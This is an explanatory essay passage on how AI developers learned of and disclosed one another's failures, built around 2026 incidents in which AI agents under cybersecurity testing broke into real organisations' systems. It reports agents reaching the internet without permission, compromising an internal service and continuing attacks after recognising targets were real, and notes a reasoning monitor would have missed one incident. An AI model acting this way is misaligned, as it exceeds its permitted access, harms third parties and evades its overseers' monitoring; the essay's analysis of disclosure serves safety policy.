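Toyota and Nvidia acted before anyone had publicly explained the crash, when competitors knew only that a car with some similarities to their own had killed someone. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its preliminary findings on 24 May, more than nine weeks after the crash. Uber's sensors had detected the pedestrian about six seconds before the impact, but Uber had disabled emergency braking while the computer was driving, and the system could not alert the human operator to brake. With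 that information, competitors could check their own cars for the same arrangement.

### The disclosures of summer 2026

The breaches by AI agents during testing in the summer of 2026 show how such news travels between AI developers.

Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, linked it to the attack on Hugging Face the next day, and announced this on 21 July. OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to begin its own review on 23 July. Anthropic had identified three incidents by 24 July, told Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July, and published its account on 30 July.

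The reason for the later disclosures is less certain. Irregular had not known about the faulty configuration until Anthropic found it. That discovery probably led Irregular to check its work for other clients. Irregular told the other affected developers in late July, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. On 4 August, OpenAI reported a separate incident in an Irregular test, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*. Meta confirmed its breach on 5 August, and Google confirmed three in September.

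News outlets sometimes reported breaches before the developers disclosed them. Fortune (2026) credits the news site The Information with first reporting Meta's breach, and The Wall Street Journal reported Google's breaches before Google confirmed them.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer made it public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 21 July | 8–10 days |
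| Earliest of Anthropic's first three | April | 30 July | 13–17 weeks |
| Google's three | May | Mid-September | 16–20 weeks |
| Anthropic's fourth | January | September | 7–9 months |

Most of the delay at Anthropic came before the company knew anything had happened. The fourth incident shows how easily a developer can miss its own failures. The AI agents that searched test records for Anthropic's July review overlooked some relevant ones, which staff found in August while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, examined 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no further incidents of similar severity.

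OpenAI told the public a day after it had linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, but some of its staff had seen the first warning signs eight weeks before that announcement. On 26 May an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. After an alert on 27 June, responders investigated and decided that the test could continue. On 5 July they found that agents had compromised an internal service, so they took it offline and tightened the controls. Cybersecurity tests resumed two days later, and the attack followed within a week. OpenAI accepts that some of the warning signs could have led to an earlier response.

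Google's delay was partly a choice. Irregular had informed the affected developers about seven weeks before Google's incidents became public. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports Google's view that it did not need to announce the incidents because its safety checks had worked as intended and the model had stopped itself each time. That argument is reasonable if the purpose of disclosure is to admit fault, but other developers could also have learned from the incidents. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 kept attacking after recognising that its target was real, so a model that stopped in a similar test would have been a useful comparison.

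A tester that several firms share can also warn them quickly, and Irregular seems to have done so within days. But only the tester's clients hear the warning, and the tester has a reason to protect them. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the company timed its public account partly to let others complete their own disclosures. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that this account left out the number of incidents and their dates. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader."

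### How long a developer can afford to wait

Whether such delays matter depends on how long a firm would wait after a rival's release. Suppose the firm's product, if safe, would earn a total of 1 at a steady rate over a year before something better replaced it. After testing, the firm estimates a 5 per cent risk that the product is unsafe. Releasing an unsafe product would cost the firm 5, and the harm would happen before anyone could withdraw it. A rival has just released a product with the same risk, and the correlation between the two risks is 0.5.

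Leaving aside any customers lost to the rival, the developer's expected payoff from releasing immediately is 0.95 − 0.05 × 5 = 0.70. If the rival fails, the risk that the developer's own product is unsafe rises to 52.5 per cent, and the developer should not release. If failures always became public within a week, waiting that week would raise the expected payoff to 0.79. If they became public only after a longer fixed delay, waiting would be worthwhile for up to about six weeks, after which the lost sales would outweigh the value of the warning.

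Waiting is less attractive when failures come to light gradually. If half of the remaining failures became public every ten weeks, this developer would do best not to wait. Waiting would be worthwhile only if half of all failures came to light within about four weeks. If an unsafe release caused a loss of 10 instead of 5, the two limits would rise to about thirteen weeks and nine. A developer that also risked losing customers to the rival would be less willing to wait.

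OpenAI's disclosure would have come soon enough for such a developer, but Anthropic's and Google's would not. The seven-week median lead on Epoch AI's index also suggests that few leading developers could wait three months without falling behind. The delays in the table make disclosure look better than it is, because the table includes only failures that became public.

Tests are probably a poor guide to how quickly news of a bad release would spread. Once millions of people are using a model, they can notice a fault that the developer's staff missed, as they did within days of the GPT-4o update. A fault that affected only a few users, or that criminals could exploit quietly, might still take months to become known.

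### What silence and inaction reveal

The longer a rival's release goes without a publicly known failure, the more reassuring it becomes. Suppose again that the two firms have a prior risk of 60 per cent and a correlation of 0.5, and that half of the failures still hidden become public every ten weeks. After seven weeks without a known failure, the firm that waited should lower its estimate of its own risk only from 60 to 54 per cent. After twenty weeks, it should lower it to 44 per cent. Proof that the rival's system was safe would lower it to 30 per cent.

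A rival's decision not to release can also be informative. In *Negative results in science*, Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti (2022) study two players who receive independent signals about the same risky project and compete to invest first. If the signals are private, a player about to invest has to consider that the other may have received bad news and given up. The first to invest may be first only because it knows less, which economists call a winner's curse. To compensate, players look for more evidence and invest later than they would if the signals were public.

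How much a developer should infer from a rival's delay depends on how likely the rival was to be ready. Suppose two developers use the same technology, so both systems are safe or both are unsafe, and the prior risk that they are unsafe is 20 per cent. Each investigates privately and has a 50 per cent chance of finding a fault if there is one. A developer that finds nothing should lower its estimate of the risk to 11 per cent. If its rival has not released, and a rival that had found no fault would have had a 50 per cent chance of being ready by now, the developer should raise its estimate to 16 per cent. If that chance were 90 per cent, it should raise its estimate to 41 per cent. The developer therefore needs to judge how close its rival was to a release, which it might guess from hiring, announcements or earlier schedules.

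If the rival had instead investigated, found nothing and published that result, the developer's estimate would have fallen to 6 per cent. With a liability of 5, releasing is worthwhile only if the estimate is below about 17 per cent, so the developer would be willing to release after seeing the published result, but would hold back after seeing a rival that was probably ready fail to act. Openness can therefore speed up a race that secrecy would slow. Bobtcheff and colleagues conclude that a cautious planner, who mainly wants to prevent bad investments, may prefer the signals to stay private.

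*Information disclosure in preemption races*, the current version of Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti's work, also gives reasons to be wary of simple transparency rules. If the players are alike and the winner takes everything, competition uses up all the gains, and how much they disclose does not affect welfare. If one discloses more than the other, welfare is highest when that difference is greatest. A policy that pushes everyone to disclose more can then do harm, especially when competition is severe. When players choose their own disclosure policies, a moderate subsidy for disclosure works best because it leads them to choose different ones.

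The earlier calculation, which found that two firms could gain a lot by exchanging test results, assumed that both would wait and then act on the results. Bobtcheff and colleagues ask how disclosure changes the race itself, which is why their conclusion seems to conflict with that finding. In 2022 they advised governments to reduce winner-takes-all competition first and to regulate transparency only once competition was mild enough. Their argument is weaker for news of an actual accident, because developers that have seen a shared technology cause harm have a clear reason to stop. If the accident were kept secret, they would at most suspect the danger.

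### What another developer would need to know

A developer that knows only that a rival has failed must guess how far the failure applies to its own system. In the earlier example, the developer was unsure whether the correlation was 0.1 or 0.7, and it raised its estimate of its own risk from 1 to 41 per cent after a catastrophe at its rival. Learning that the cause was specific to the rival would lower the estimate to 11 per cent, and learning that the cause was shared would raise it to 70 per cent. The developer might reasonably run extra tests in the first case and stop a release in the second.

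The first account of a failure's cause can be wrong. In July, Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because its models had seemed to believe they were in a simulation. By September, it thought instead that the models had been too ready to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet, and reckless in pursuing their task. A competitor that relied on the July account might have checked only its test environments. The later account gave it a reason to examine its models as well.

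It also matters which version of the system failed. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) named GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", which could have led competitors to think that a dangerous product was about to go on sale. A week later OpenAI explained that the second model was an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release. By late August, OpenAI was saying in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that this prototype had been the main cause of the attack and was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Knowing the prototype's scale would help a competitor judge which of its own models to worry about.

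Both companies had run these tests without the safeguards they put on public products. Anthropic later checked which safeguards would have helped. The filters on its Claude Fable 5 model would have blocked the three main incidents. But a monitor that read the models' written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Any developer that relies on similar monitoring can use that finding, even if its own model has never behaved this way.

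Other developers also need to know how many times the failure occurred and out of how many attempts. Anthropic's first three incidents came from six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. When it later rebuilt one of the scenarios as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. The first rate measures how often such a situation arose and went wrong across a large testing programme, while the simulation rates measure how often a model acted harmfully once it was in one. For a product on sale, developers would need to know how many people used it, what they used it for, and how many of them encountered the fault.

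By these standards, some disclosures were much more useful than others. Meta would not give more details about what its model had done, according to NPR (2026). The Record contrasts Irregular's account with the UK AI Security Institute's report on its own evaluation, which named the models, counted the incidents and gave the times when staff detected them. METR and Redwood Research, another independent group, published 91 pages on the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, as reported in Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The warning signs of May and June fell outside that period.

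Developers have good reasons to withhold details that could expose victims or help attackers. Anthropic published the record of the Mythos 5 incident but initially held back its records of the other incidents to protect the organisations affected. Other developers can still learn a lot without these details. Anthropic, for example, now tests its own models in a situation inspired by part of OpenAI's incident.

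### Who receives incident reports

In the United States, developers had no general federal duty to tell the public about failures like these. After Meta's disclosure, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) sent a letter calling for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations for evaluations of frontier models. Laws in the European Union, California and New York require developers to send some reports to governments, but competitors have no right to see them.

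The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, and up to fifteen for other harms. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, gives developers fifteen days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires reports to the state within 72 hours.

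All these deadlines are much shorter than most of the delays in the summer of 2026. But a developer can't report an incident it hasn't found, so the deadlines would have done little to shorten the months in which Anthropic was unaware of its own incidents. Many of the incidents might not have qualified for reporting anyway. California's definition mainly covers death, injury and catastrophic harm, along with models that deceive their developers to escape control in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. None of the developers reported that anyone had been hurt.

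California also keeps individual reports out of its public records. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services is to publish an anonymised summary each year. A developer could use the summary to design better tests, but it would usually arrive too late to affect a particular release.

Companies could warn each other faster through a private channel. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Outsiders can't easily tell how much the members share. Anthropic attributes its July review to OpenAI's public announcement. Smaller developers outside the Forum would miss any warning that stayed within it.

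Such a channel would also affect the race between its members. If they could rely on each other to report every fault they found, they would take the absence of a report to mean that no fault had been found. They would stop sooner after a failure and, as in the work of Bobtcheff and colleagues, probably release sooner when they had heard nothing.
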